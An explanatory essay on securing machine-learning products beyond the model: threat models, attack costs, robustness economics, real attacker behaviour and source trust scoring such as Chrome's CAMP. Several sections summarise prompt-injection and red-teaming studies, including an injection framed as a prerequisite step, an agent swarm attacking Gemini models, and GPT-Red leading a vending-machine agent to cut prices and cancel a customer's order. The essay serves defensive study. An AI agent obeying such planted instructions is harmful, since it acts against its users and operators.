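# Securing machine learning products beyond the model: input trust, crowd labels and interface design

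## Why a robust model is not yet a secure product

Machine learning software derives its rules from examples instead of taking them from a programmer. Mail providers use it to catch spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), antivirus companies use it to recognise malicious files, and a growing number of firms connect language models, which read and write text, to their customers' inboxes, browsers and source code. These products have opponents, such as spammers, who earn money when a filter errs and so have a reason to study how it works.

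Much of the research on machine learning security deals with the model, the component that training produces. A phishing model, for example, takes in an email and outputs a number that estimates how likely it is to be phishing. The product also includes everything the company ships with the model, such as the code that fetches the mail, the rule that sends a message to the spam folder when the number exceeds 0.9, the warning banner and the button for reporting mistakes. The essay *AI as systems not just models* compares the model to a car's engine, which supplies the power but can't go anywhere by itself.

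Model robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, a robust phishing filter still catches a scam after the sender replaces some letters with lookalikes from another alphabet. Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it, as when a malware author pads a malicious program with harmless code until a scanner passes it. Poisoning happens earlier, in the data or labels a model learns from. A spammer might open a few hundred accounts, send them spam and mark it all as legitimate, and the next version of the filter would then learn from those marks.

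An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. An agent arranging a trip, for example, may read the invitation, buy the ticket and write to the host. Agents are the main target of prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to redirect a model by planting instructions in content it reads. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF whose hidden instructions make an email assistant delete its user's messages.

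### The path of one input

Take an email with a link in it, on its way through a phishing filter.

```
source → filter → model → program logic → action → user
                    ↑                               │
                    └── reports become labels ──────┘
```

| Stage | What happens to the email | What an attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A server sends the message | Register a fresh web address, or break into an honest person's account and write from there |
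| Filter | Simple rules drop mail from blocked addresses and reject malformed files | Change addresses; use a format that the rules do not cover |
| Model | A classifier scores the text and the link | Reword the message until the score falls; corrupt the labels behind the next version |
| Program logic | Code compares the score with a threshold and combines it with other scores | Find a combination that the code handles wrongly |
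| Action | The product delivers, quarantines or deletes the message | Get a rival's honest mail quarantined |
| User | The recipient reads the message and any warning | Talk the recipient into ignoring the warning |

Model robustness concerns only one stage of the path from input to action. An attacker can also be a customer, whose reports may end up in the training data. In an agent, the result of each action (a web page, a file, a reply) also comes back as a new input. An agent's last stages also carry more risk, since the action may be a payment or a command on someone's computer.

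### What a review of deployed systems found

Researchers have usually measured robustness on image classifiers. An attacker may replace a test image x with any image x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε is so small that a person would hardly notice the change. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly. The measure makes models easy to compare, but it assumes that attackers stay within this limit. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that most real attackers cannot make such fine changes to what the model receives and have no reason to restrict themselves to small changes. They cite an experiment in which researchers projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings onto and around a road, and made an autonomous vehicle stop or veer out of its lane. A model with excellent robust accuracy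 can still fail in this situation, because a projected stop sign looks like a stop sign.

The paper comes from a team at the University of Washington and Microsoft Research with specialists in machine learning theory, robustness, large-scale reliability and systems security. The team had unusual access to machine learning systems that already had millions of users, and attacked them with full knowledge of how they worked. The vulnerabilities often came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. The team adds that making each model more accurate would not have been enough to fix them.

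One such flaw arises where a model works on the output of another model. In an invented example, a voice assistant uses one model to check that a live person is speaking and another to turn the speech into commands. The builders of the transcriber assumed that only live speech would reach it. When a recording gets past the check, the transcriber processes input it wasn't designed for, and no later stage catches the error. Evtimov and colleagues write that if the input is a deliberate attack, it compromises the full system. Even accidental junk makes the later stages behave in undefined ways, which gives an attacker clues about the system's internals.

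Improving a product's models may help less than changing how the code combines their outputs. Suppose a mail product runs two phishing models, each of which misses 10% of phishing messages, and their errors are independent. If the code blocks a message when either model flags it, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the phishing gets through. If the code blocks a message only when both models flag it, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% gets through. Requiring both flags does reduce false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, the product blocks about 2% of it under the "either" rule and 0.01% under the "both" rule. But even if both models' miss rates were halved, the "both" rule would still let through almost 10% of phishing, about ten times as much as the "either" rule did with the worse models. Under attack, the misses are also unlikely to be independent, since a message tuned to get past one model will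 often get past the other.

The paper doesn't establish how common such flaws are. It is an experience report in which Evtimov and colleagues leave the product unnamed and publish no measurements, such as a count of flaws or a success rate for their attacks. Their account of attacking a serious product with access to its design is decent evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though only weak evidence of how much it contributes to the total risk.

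### Raising the cost of an attack

The same review found that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even when they know every software component and all of the model's parameters. The extra attempts matter because security engineers try to make breaking a system take more effort and money than it is worth, since they don't expect to build one that nobody can break. They call that effort and money the work factor, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set down as a principle for protecting computer systems in 1975. The work factor depends on the attacker's equipment. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. A person who types one guess every five seconds needs up to 26 days to try them all, while a machine that tries a million a second needs less than half a second.

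Evtimov and colleagues apply the idea to cameras. Someone who can upload pixels straight to an image recognition service can replace the whole picture with almost no effort. Getting past a physical camera requires a projector in the right position or an object whose pattern misleads the model, and designing such an object takes expertise and knowledge of the model's internals. Objects that mislead depth sensors are even harder to make and more conspicuous. On video, the team's adversarial objects worked in some frames and failed in others, so a product can treat flickering predictions as a possible sign of attack. These defenses make the product harder to attack without changing the model.

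Perhaps the plainest reason a robust model does not make a secure product is that attackers take the cheapest route. If the routes into a product cost c₁, …, cₙ, the product's work factor is min(c₁, …, cₙ). For example, if evading a phishing model costs $100 and a stolen mailbox that the filter trusts costs $150 (both prices are invented), making the model so robust that evasion costs $100,000 raises the product's work factor by only $50. Costs add up only where the attacker must get past several barriers in turn to reach the same goal, and even then only if the trick that defeats one barrier does not also defeat the next.

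### Does safety belong in the model?

Even a robust model cannot make some judgements, because its input lacks the information they depend on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) build a general argument on this point in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their leading example is a request for a language model to write a phishing email. Such an email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link, as thousands of honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better defences are at the receiving end, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

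The same argument applies to a filter on the receiving side. Suppose 1,000 identically worded messages arrive in a day, telling readers that the project folder has moved and they should sign in again, and 30 of them link to a fake sign-in page. A model given only the wording must assign all 1,000 the same score, so it either passes the 30 malicious messages or blocks the 970 legitimate ones. In general, if a share p of identical inputs is malicious, any fixed rule that uses the input alone will misclassify at least a share min(p, 1 − p) of them. More training cannot lower this minimum, but checking the link or the sender does. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes a related proposal for chatbots that refuse dangerous requests. If a safety system infers the context from the request, an adversary can make that context up, so the paper proposes verifying the user through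 an institutional affiliation or know-your-customer checks like those of a bank.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, replied in May 2024 with a post titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, that finding the best place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either one do not help.

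The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor restrict their claim mainly to misuse, say that work on aligning models is not useless, and allow exceptions for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person in the picture agreed. They added that refusing all nudity is still worthwhile for many developers, while refusing all emails is not. Whether to refuse a whole category therefore depends largely on how much legitimate use would be lost. Narayanan and Kapoor establish that a model cannot settle a question whose answer lies outside its input. O'Keefe establishes that there are still some questions a model can settle, or can settle without blocking too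 much legitimate use, but does not show which. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) accommodates both positions by sorting controls into three layers: the training data, the model's weights and internal representations, and guardrails around the deployed system.

### How robust models are now

Prompt injection is a fair test of what work on the model can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument applies less strongly to it. This makes sense because a user's request and an instruction planted in a PDF come from different sources, so a model often has the information it needs to tell them apart.

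In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (prompts with which users get a model to break its own rules). Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Those papers had typically tested against fixed collections of old attacks or generic attack programs. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change the attack to suit it. Their attacks run in a loop that proposes some texts, scores them by how the target responds, and uses the best to write the next batch. They ran the loop with software and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

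One of these defences, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps to it. Attack success rates against it rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. The injection that worked presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for the user's request rather than disputing the request. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Separate detectors in front of the model did little better, with success rates above 90% against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

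Papers on new defences have since become more careful about what they claim. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, claims robustness only against attacks written without regard to the model under test. The team also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking program received no signal it could use to improve, and they did not count its failure as evidence of robustness. They call robustness to adaptive attackers an open question.

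Training a model against an attacker that keeps learning seems to work better than training it against a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained together with a set of defending models, each side improving against the other. OpenAI then used the attacker's output in training GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model at the time, which now fails on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct prompt injections. That figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training material. OpenAI also turned GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it at $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The system did not allow prices below $0.50, so the one limit that evidently held was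 set outside the model. A minimum price tied to each item's cost would have stopped both price tricks.

In the most recent measurement, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent carries out a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and meets a prompt injection in the last tool result it reads. The attacker wants the agent to take a harmless but unrelated action, such as logging a blood pressure reading. Because the action is harmless, a model cannot pass merely by recognising a dangerous request and has to stick to its user's instructions. Sixteen attacking agents in eight teams shared notes and a leaderboard and had up to 320 tries per scenario. The researchers switched off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models.

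| Defending model | Resisted Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

The best model has improved a lot, but its score still depends on who attacks it and for how long. Gemini 4 Argon resisted everything that three weaker Gemini models tried within 150 attempts, but lost a third of the scenarios to a copy of itself with the full budget. Fixed tests would not have revealed this, because fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models. Even against a model that scores 66%, an attacker who can work on four such scenarios, picked at random, has a chance of 1 − 0.66⁴, or about 81%, of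 breaking at least one.

Kurakin and colleagues also attacked a model with its surrounding defences in place. Gemini 3.6 Flash, as offered through Google's cloud service, resisted their method in 74 of 80 scenarios, far better than the 1% resistance they measured for the bare model at full attack budget. The comparison is loose because the 80 scenarios came from an older test and the attacker was weaker and had only 25 tries. They conclude that defences against prompt injection should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) goes further and treats the model as an untrusted component of the product.

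## Working out who would attack and what it would cost them

How much protection a product needs, in the model or around it, depends on who would want to break it and what they would have to spend. Security engineers work this out in a threat model, which describes the attackers that a product should withstand. For example, a firm that runs a phishing filter on its accounts department's mail could use a threat model to answer five questions.

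1. What must not happen? A clerk pays a forged invoice. ("The filter misjudges an email" would be too narrow, since a fraudster may get paid without sending any email.)
2. Who gains from it? Fraudsters who collect the payment. If a typical invoice is $5,000, they can afford to spend days on one firm.
3. What can they change? The wording, the link, the attachment and the sending address. They can't change the firm's own record of the bank account it used for this supplier last time.
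4. What do they know? Probably nothing about the filter's internals, but they may be able to buy the same filter and try out drafts on it.
5. What is their cheapest route? Possibly a phone call, in which the fraudster poses as the supplier and reads out new bank details.

That route bypasses the filter. Requiring clerks to call the supplier back on the number already on file would stop the attack whether it came by phone or email.

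### What attackers can change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers that limit attackers to the usual tiny changes to a randomly chosen input, and asked who would attack under that limit. They sorted attackers by which inputs the attackers could submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
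|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could notice | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Anything that would not look suspicious to a person | Someone banned from a building walks in disguised, past face recognition and guards |
| Anything that carries a certain content or function | Spam has to deliver its advertisement, and malware has to run |
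| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture. Spammers often compose an image from scratch, so it has no original to resemble.

Even where a subtle change would work, a crude one is often easier. Researchers often use the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Carmakers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Similarly, a driver could design a number plate that a traffic camera's software misreads, but the photo would then go to a human reviewer. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs is meant to make it unreadable to the reviewer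 as well.

Attackers may not need to alter their inputs. If a filter misses 1% of ordinary phishing messages, someone who sends 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Many methods for making a model robust also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. If such a method raised the miss rate to 3%, about 100 messages would give the same chance. Gilmer and colleagues therefore recommend treating lost accuracy as lost security by default.

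Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, set out a different view in it. He holds that security depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and carry it over to other models. A lucky message gets through once, while a method of evasion may keep working until the defender notices. Which view fits better depends on the attacker's goal. The phone thief needs a single success, but a spammer needs thousands and will pay for such a method.

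### What outsiders can see and try

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders can access in their systems. In about a third of the systems, outsiders can submit inputs and see the results. In a quarter, they can access nothing. About 35% of the systems are open to attacks that use queries alone, while 4% give outsiders what they need for an attack that relies on the model's internals.

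Query limits were mostly either tight or absent. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries and 16% allowed any number, while only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Of the 11 published query attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, 8 needed 100 to 1,000 queries and 2 needed fewer than 100. A tight limit would therefore stop most of these attacks from a single account, though an attacker may open many accounts. The answers are self-reported and cover only the channels that practitioners know about, so real exposure may be higher.

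### When a robust model pays for itself

A robust model costs more to train and usually gives up some accuracy. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, weigh these costs against the attacks it would stop. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust version gives up, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, and their equation lets attacks beat the robust model only as often as it errs on honest inputs, which is 1 − A + z. The expected cost per prediction is then:

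- ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p
- robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling what they share leaves

c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on honest inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is still worth accepting:

z = c_a p A / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

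The table works this out for an ordinary model with an accuracy of 95%.

| Situation | p | c_a / c_n | Largest acceptable loss z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful attack costs as much as any other error | 1% | 1 | 0.95 points |
| A successful attack costs 50 times as much | 1% | 50 | 32 points |
| The same, but the surrounding system stops nine attacks in ten | 0.1% | 50 | 4.5 points |
| The same, but the surrounding system cuts the damage per attack by nine tenths | 1% | 5 | 4.6 points |
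| The system does both | 0.1% | 5 | 0.5 points |

Measures outside the model change the value of robustness because a robust model helps only against attacks that reach it, but loses accuracy across all legitimate inputs. If a block on newly registered web addresses stops an attack, the robust model provides no benefit against that attack. A cap on payments has a similar effect because it lowers c_a. The formula depends almost entirely on the product of p and c_a, so cutting either to a tenth gives nearly the same result.

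A filter that lost 32 points of accuracy would be right only 63% of the time, which is too inaccurate for sorting mail. The formula allows this partly because it treats all ordinary errors as equally harmful, although losing a job offer does more harm than finding an advertisement in the inbox. In practice, such a large z means that attacks are costing the firm so much that nearly any measure against them would save money, and the firm should look for a cheaper one.

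Training a robust model also costs more. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. If every error costs $1, p is 1% and the robust model gives up 0.5 points of accuracy, it saves 0.0095 − 0.005 = $0.0045 per prediction. An extra $100,000 of training then pays for itself after about 22 million predictions. Published robust models have had trouble meeting even the simpler test that leaves out training costs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust image classifier beats the undefended model only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time, and another is never the best choice.

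Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models, but make exceptions for governments, banks and firms that supply models to other firms. A robust model may also be needed where customers receive a copy of the product and can take it apart. Researchers took apart the antivirus program Cylance and found the list it used to avoid flagging harmless software. Adding strings from that list to malicious files made Cylance classify the files as harmless.

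### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that robust models work. If attacks instead beat the ordinary model with probability q and the robust one with probability s, the largest acceptable loss becomes z = c_a p(q − s) / (c_n(1 − p)). The adaptive attackers described earlier beat most of the defences they faced more than 90% of the time. With q = 1 and s = 0.9, the acceptable loss in the 50-times case falls from 32 points to 5. The ordinary model may also do better than Raff and colleagues assume. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tried easy, realistic changes to phishing websites and found that they degraded detectors by 3 to 10% and left some unaffected. Where q is that low, even a perfectly robust model adds little protection.

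Firms also rarely know p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand to put an upper limit on it. If none of n sampled inputs is an attack, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so it takes about 3,000 clean samples to show that p is under 0.1%. This only works if the people checking can recognise an attack.

Raff and colleagues' weakest assumption is that the probability of poisoning is about zero. They call poisoning unrealistic unless the victim is negligent, arguing that it often fails in careful tests and that firms can check who labels their data or return to an older copy. They looked for real cases by attackers without inside knowledge and found none, but they had excluded incidents that relied on human effort alone. This ruled out Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter until users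 taught it to post racist messages.

Later results contradict this view. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6% of respondents had publicly accessible training data. Among those who kept theirs closed, at least 42% still took some of it from public sources, and 17% took more than half. An attacker who can edit those sources could alter the training data without access to the firm. The survey supports Raff and colleagues on one point. Many published attacks assume control of 10 to 30% of the data, which few respondents' systems would allow, though some attacks alter less than 3%.

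### What real attackers have done

Much of the academic work on evasion uses gradients, which show what small changes to an input would move the model's output most. Computing them takes access to the model's internals or to a good copy of the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals use gradients. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures with over 1,600 reports at the time. Searching it for "evasion" returned two results, and searching for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

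The researchers then studied pages from a security company whose phishing detector compares screenshots of web pages with known brands. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. The most common tricks were restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

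Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove how anyone made these pages. Their sample also misses pages that fooled the detector completely, because those would not have made it uncertain. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, instead studies emails that passed every filter at five companies over ten months before recipients reported them. To analyse these emails, the team had to build a tool that gets around cloaking, where a phishing site shows a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners. Cloaking defeats even a perfectly robust model, because the page the model judges is harmless.

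Attackers who use simple methods aren't necessarily amateurs. *Facebook Immune System*, an early account of Facebook's defences by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with ample funding, full-time skilled staff and worldwide networks of hijacked computers. They use simple tricks because those tricks are profitable. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook later had to get past. One layer looks for automated behaviour, another for fake or stolen accounts, and another for unusual activity such as posting too fast. Models judge the content only after these checks. A spammer who gets blocked usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the response may be a ban, a puzzle to solve or nothing at all for a while. This makes it hard to improve an attack by trial and error.

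The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an evasion takes. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams evaded every detector on every page. The winners, two specialists, used 320 queries but finished on the last of 42 days because they had deliberately waited to see what others did. Third place went to one person who used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team used the most queries of the four, 9,982, but probably ran a script that took little human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues said in a 2023 talk that only three of the 88 research papers they had reviewed gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

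Surveys of practitioners have found that attacks on models are uncommon compared with ordinary break-ins. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Three of these were evasion, though respondents doubted that two of the three were deliberate. The other two were poisoning. In one, workers labelling training data at a partner company stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would replace them.

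These counts are probably too low, because people are unlikely to report types of attack they don't know about. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and found that most had no tools for detecting or responding to attacks on their models. In an interview study summarised in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common attack types. The surveys and the phishing sample also date from 2023 or earlier, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

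### Whether AI has made skill cheap

In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that the company did not worry much about gradient-based evasion because the costly part for criminals was engineering a tool that could produce many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. An AI agent could do much of that engineering. The agent swarm that Kurakin and colleagues ran against Gemini models wrote, tested and revised its own prompt injections, the kind of work that made the phishing contest slow.

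Attackers also don't need gradients to automate a search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on the model that Gmail uses to identify file types, and notes that an attacker could make random changes and keep whichever work best. Such a search needs feedback, and some products give outsiders very little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers models that monitor network traffic for intruders. Outsiders can't inspect or query these models, and the paper judges simple blind changes to be the most practical attack. Its claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients against such models comes from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, and the paper adds no new observations of criminals.

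There is little direct evidence on what attacks cost. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, includes a comment that there are more AI-enabled tools for attacking IT services and refining attacks aimed at people. That comment is an opinion about the number of tools and doesn't address the cost of a successful attack.

Some consequences are predictable even without a price. If an attack costs F to design and k per message to send, and each message returns w on average, it breaks even at n = F / (w − k) messages. With invented figures of F = $2,000, k = $0.01 and w = $0.50, a fraudster needs about 4,100 recipients and would not design an attack for a firm of 500 people. If an AI agent cuts the design cost to $100, about 200 recipients are enough, so the firm's p rises although nothing about the firm has changed. Raff and colleagues expect that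 if a company works only on ordinary security and model accuracy, attacking the model will eventually become the cheapest way in. They therefore want robustness on such a company's long-term plan even where it does not pay today.

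## Scoring how far an input can be trusted

Raff and colleagues' formula uses a single p, the share of inputs that are attacks, for a whole product. But p varies a lot between sources, and the product can often identify the source. For example, a mail server can identify the machine that delivered a message, and a browser can identify the website that offered a file. A trust score uses an input's source and history, as well as its content, to estimate how likely the input is to be harmful.

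Source and history are useful because attackers have less control over them than over the content, which they write themselves and can easily rewrite. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which deals with false documents planted for language models to find, points out that a defence limited to the text works in "exactly the space the attacker controls". History is harder to fake. Anyone can register a new web address, but an attacker who wants one with five years of honest traffic has to buy or steal it. History also helps when the content is unreadable. Google (2024) describes thieves who pack malware into password-protected archives, which hide the contents from virus scanners, but the browser still has a record of which site the archive came from.

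### Base rates and Bayes' rule

The base rate is the share of inputs that are malicious before the product checks any of them. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious items, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and screens a million items from each of two sources.

| | Established source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Malicious items | 100 | 50,000 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 47,500 |
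| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.9% | 83% |

The same detector is nearly useless as a judge of the first source and quite good as a judge of the second. The general formula is Bayes' rule. If d is the share of malicious items the detector catches and f the share of harmless items it flags, then

P(malicious | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The rule is easier to use with odds, because the odds of malice after an alarm are the odds before it multiplied by d/f, which is 95 here. Odds of 1 to 9,999 become about 1 to 105, and odds of 1 to 19 become 5 to 1. A product can therefore set a different threshold for each source. If it should delete a message only when the odds of malice are at least 9 to 1, the evidence from the content has to multiply the odds by about 90,000 for the established source and by 171 for the new one.

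*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that 439 of the 125,555 domains that search engines returned, or about 0.35%, carried a malicious label. At that rate, a quarter of the detector's alarms would be correct. That share depends on what the product is trying to catch. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that 4.3% of top-ranked results came from content farms and similar low-credibility sites. If a detector for those sites had the same error rates, about 81% of its alarms would be correct.

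A quick first check can raise the base rate of malicious inputs for a more thorough one. Chrome sends suspicious downloads for a slower, deeper scan, and according to Tom's Guide's *Google is giving Chrome a major upgrade to keep you safe*, these files are over 50 times more likely to be flagged as malware. If a first check like this raised the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 0.9% to 32%.

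This arithmetic assumes that the detector's error rates are the same for every source, but they may well differ. The detector may mistake an unknown developer's installer for malware more often than a large company's. Multiplying a bad source score by a bad content score would then count the same suspicion twice, so the error rates need to be measured separately for new and established sources.

### A worked case: CAMP

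Google built CAMP (Content-Agnostic Malware Protection) into Chrome to judge Windows programs when users download them, without looking inside the files (Abu Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, *CAMP*, 2013).

1. The browser compares the download's address with a list of known malware sites stored on the user's computer. If it finds a match, it warns the user at once.
2. It checks whether the file is of a type that could do harm, then compares the website and the signer with a list of trusted ones. (A signer is a publisher who attaches a cryptographic signature to the file.) A site or signer joins this list after 90 days of downloads without any sign of malice. The local checks settle about 70% of downloads.
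3. For the other 30%, the browser sends Google a description of the download, including the server's web and IP addresses, the pages that led there, the file's size, its signature and its hash (a short fingerprint computed from the contents). The file itself stays on the computer.
4. Google's server looks up the history of each feature. If it has seen ten downloads from an IP address and six were malicious, the entry for that address is 6/10. The server keeps similar counts for neighbouring addresses and for the website, over the past 1, 7 and 90 days. (A later passage of the paper lists windows of 1, 7, 14, 28 and 98 days.)
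5. Simple rules turn the counts into a verdict. A download is "malicious" if one of its features has a long enough history with a high enough share of malware. It is "unknown" if Google has never analysed the file, it has no trusted signature, and neither the file nor its site is popular. Anything else is "benign".
6. The browser completes a benign download silently. For the other two verdicts it shows a warning and offers to delete the file.
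7. The server adds the request to its counts, but only after a filter has removed requests that don't seem to come from ordinary users, such as a flood from one address or network. Without the filter, an attacker could make a file look popular by requesting it thousands of times. The filter can be crude, because discarding an honest request does the user no harm.

Google preferred these rules to a larger learned model because staff could see why a false alarm had happened. Each rule catches little malware by itself. When Abu Rajab and colleagues set the thresholds so that more than 95% of a rule's alarms were correct, the website rules caught under 20% of malware and the IP address rules under 15%. The complete set caught about 70%.

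One gang's campaign shows why the history of a source was worth collecting. In February 2012 the gang was distributing a fake antivirus program that made computers unusable until the owner paid. Over two weeks it used more than 13,000 web addresses from a free provider, half of them active for less than seven minutes, so block lists could not keep up. The file changed about every ten minutes, and only one of 40 antivirus engines recognised the sample that Google submitted. CAMP had no history for the new addresses or files, so at first it returned "unknown" and warned users anyway. But the gang used only five IP addresses throughout, presumably because few defenders were blocking by IP address.

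### What CAMP's accuracy figure means

The evaluation ran from February to July 2012 with about 200 million users, who sent 8 to 10 million requests a day. By the end CAMP was 98.6% accurate. It also flagged about 5 million malware downloads a month that Google's existing block list had missed.

Accuracy exaggerates how well CAMP works because most downloads are harmless, as Abu Rajab and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report the share of requests that were for malware, but it can be estimated. If CAMP caught 70% of malware and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, its 98.6% accuracy implies that malware made up about 1.4% of requests. A system that approved every download would then have been 98.6% accurate too. By the same estimate, about half of CAMP's warnings were for files that counted as harmless.

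Some of those files may have been malware after all, because the labels treated as correct came from Google's own analysis system, which runs a file in a virtual machine and monitors its behavior. Google had tuned this system to avoid flagging clean files, even if it missed some malware. Malware that both the system and CAMP missed therefore counted as a success for CAMP, and malware that only CAMP caught counted against it. Google compared the system's results on 2,200 files with those of commercial antivirus engines ten days later. At least a fifth of the engines flagged 99% of the files the system had labeled malicious, but also 12% of those it had labeled clean, many of which were adware.

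The comparison with antivirus products has a similar problem. Four engines together detected fewer than 40% of the files that CAMP classified as malicious. Abu Rajab and colleagues conclude that the engines missed malware, because CAMP has few false positives, but the claim of few false positives also rests on Google's labels. The sites behind the "unknown" verdicts provide better evidence. By the next day, 74% of them had disappeared from users' requests, which rarely happens with honest software publishers.

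### How Chrome, Windows and Gmail score sources now

Chrome still starts with a list on the user's device. According to Google's *How Chrome Safe Browsing keeps your browsing data private*, if an address isn't on that list of safe sites, Chrome sends an obfuscated part of it to Google through a server that hides the user's IP address. Users who turn on Enhanced Protection share more, including full addresses and samples of page content, and can have suspicious files scanned. Google's *Defending 1 billion Chrome users with Enhanced Protection* reports over 300,000 of these scans a month, so the system now checks content, which CAMP ignored. Chrome's warnings have two levels, which 9to5Google (2024) lists as "suspicious" for lower confidence and "dangerous" for high confidence. Google still gives "an uncommon or unfamiliar file" as a reason for blocking a download, which is close to CAMP's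 "unknown".

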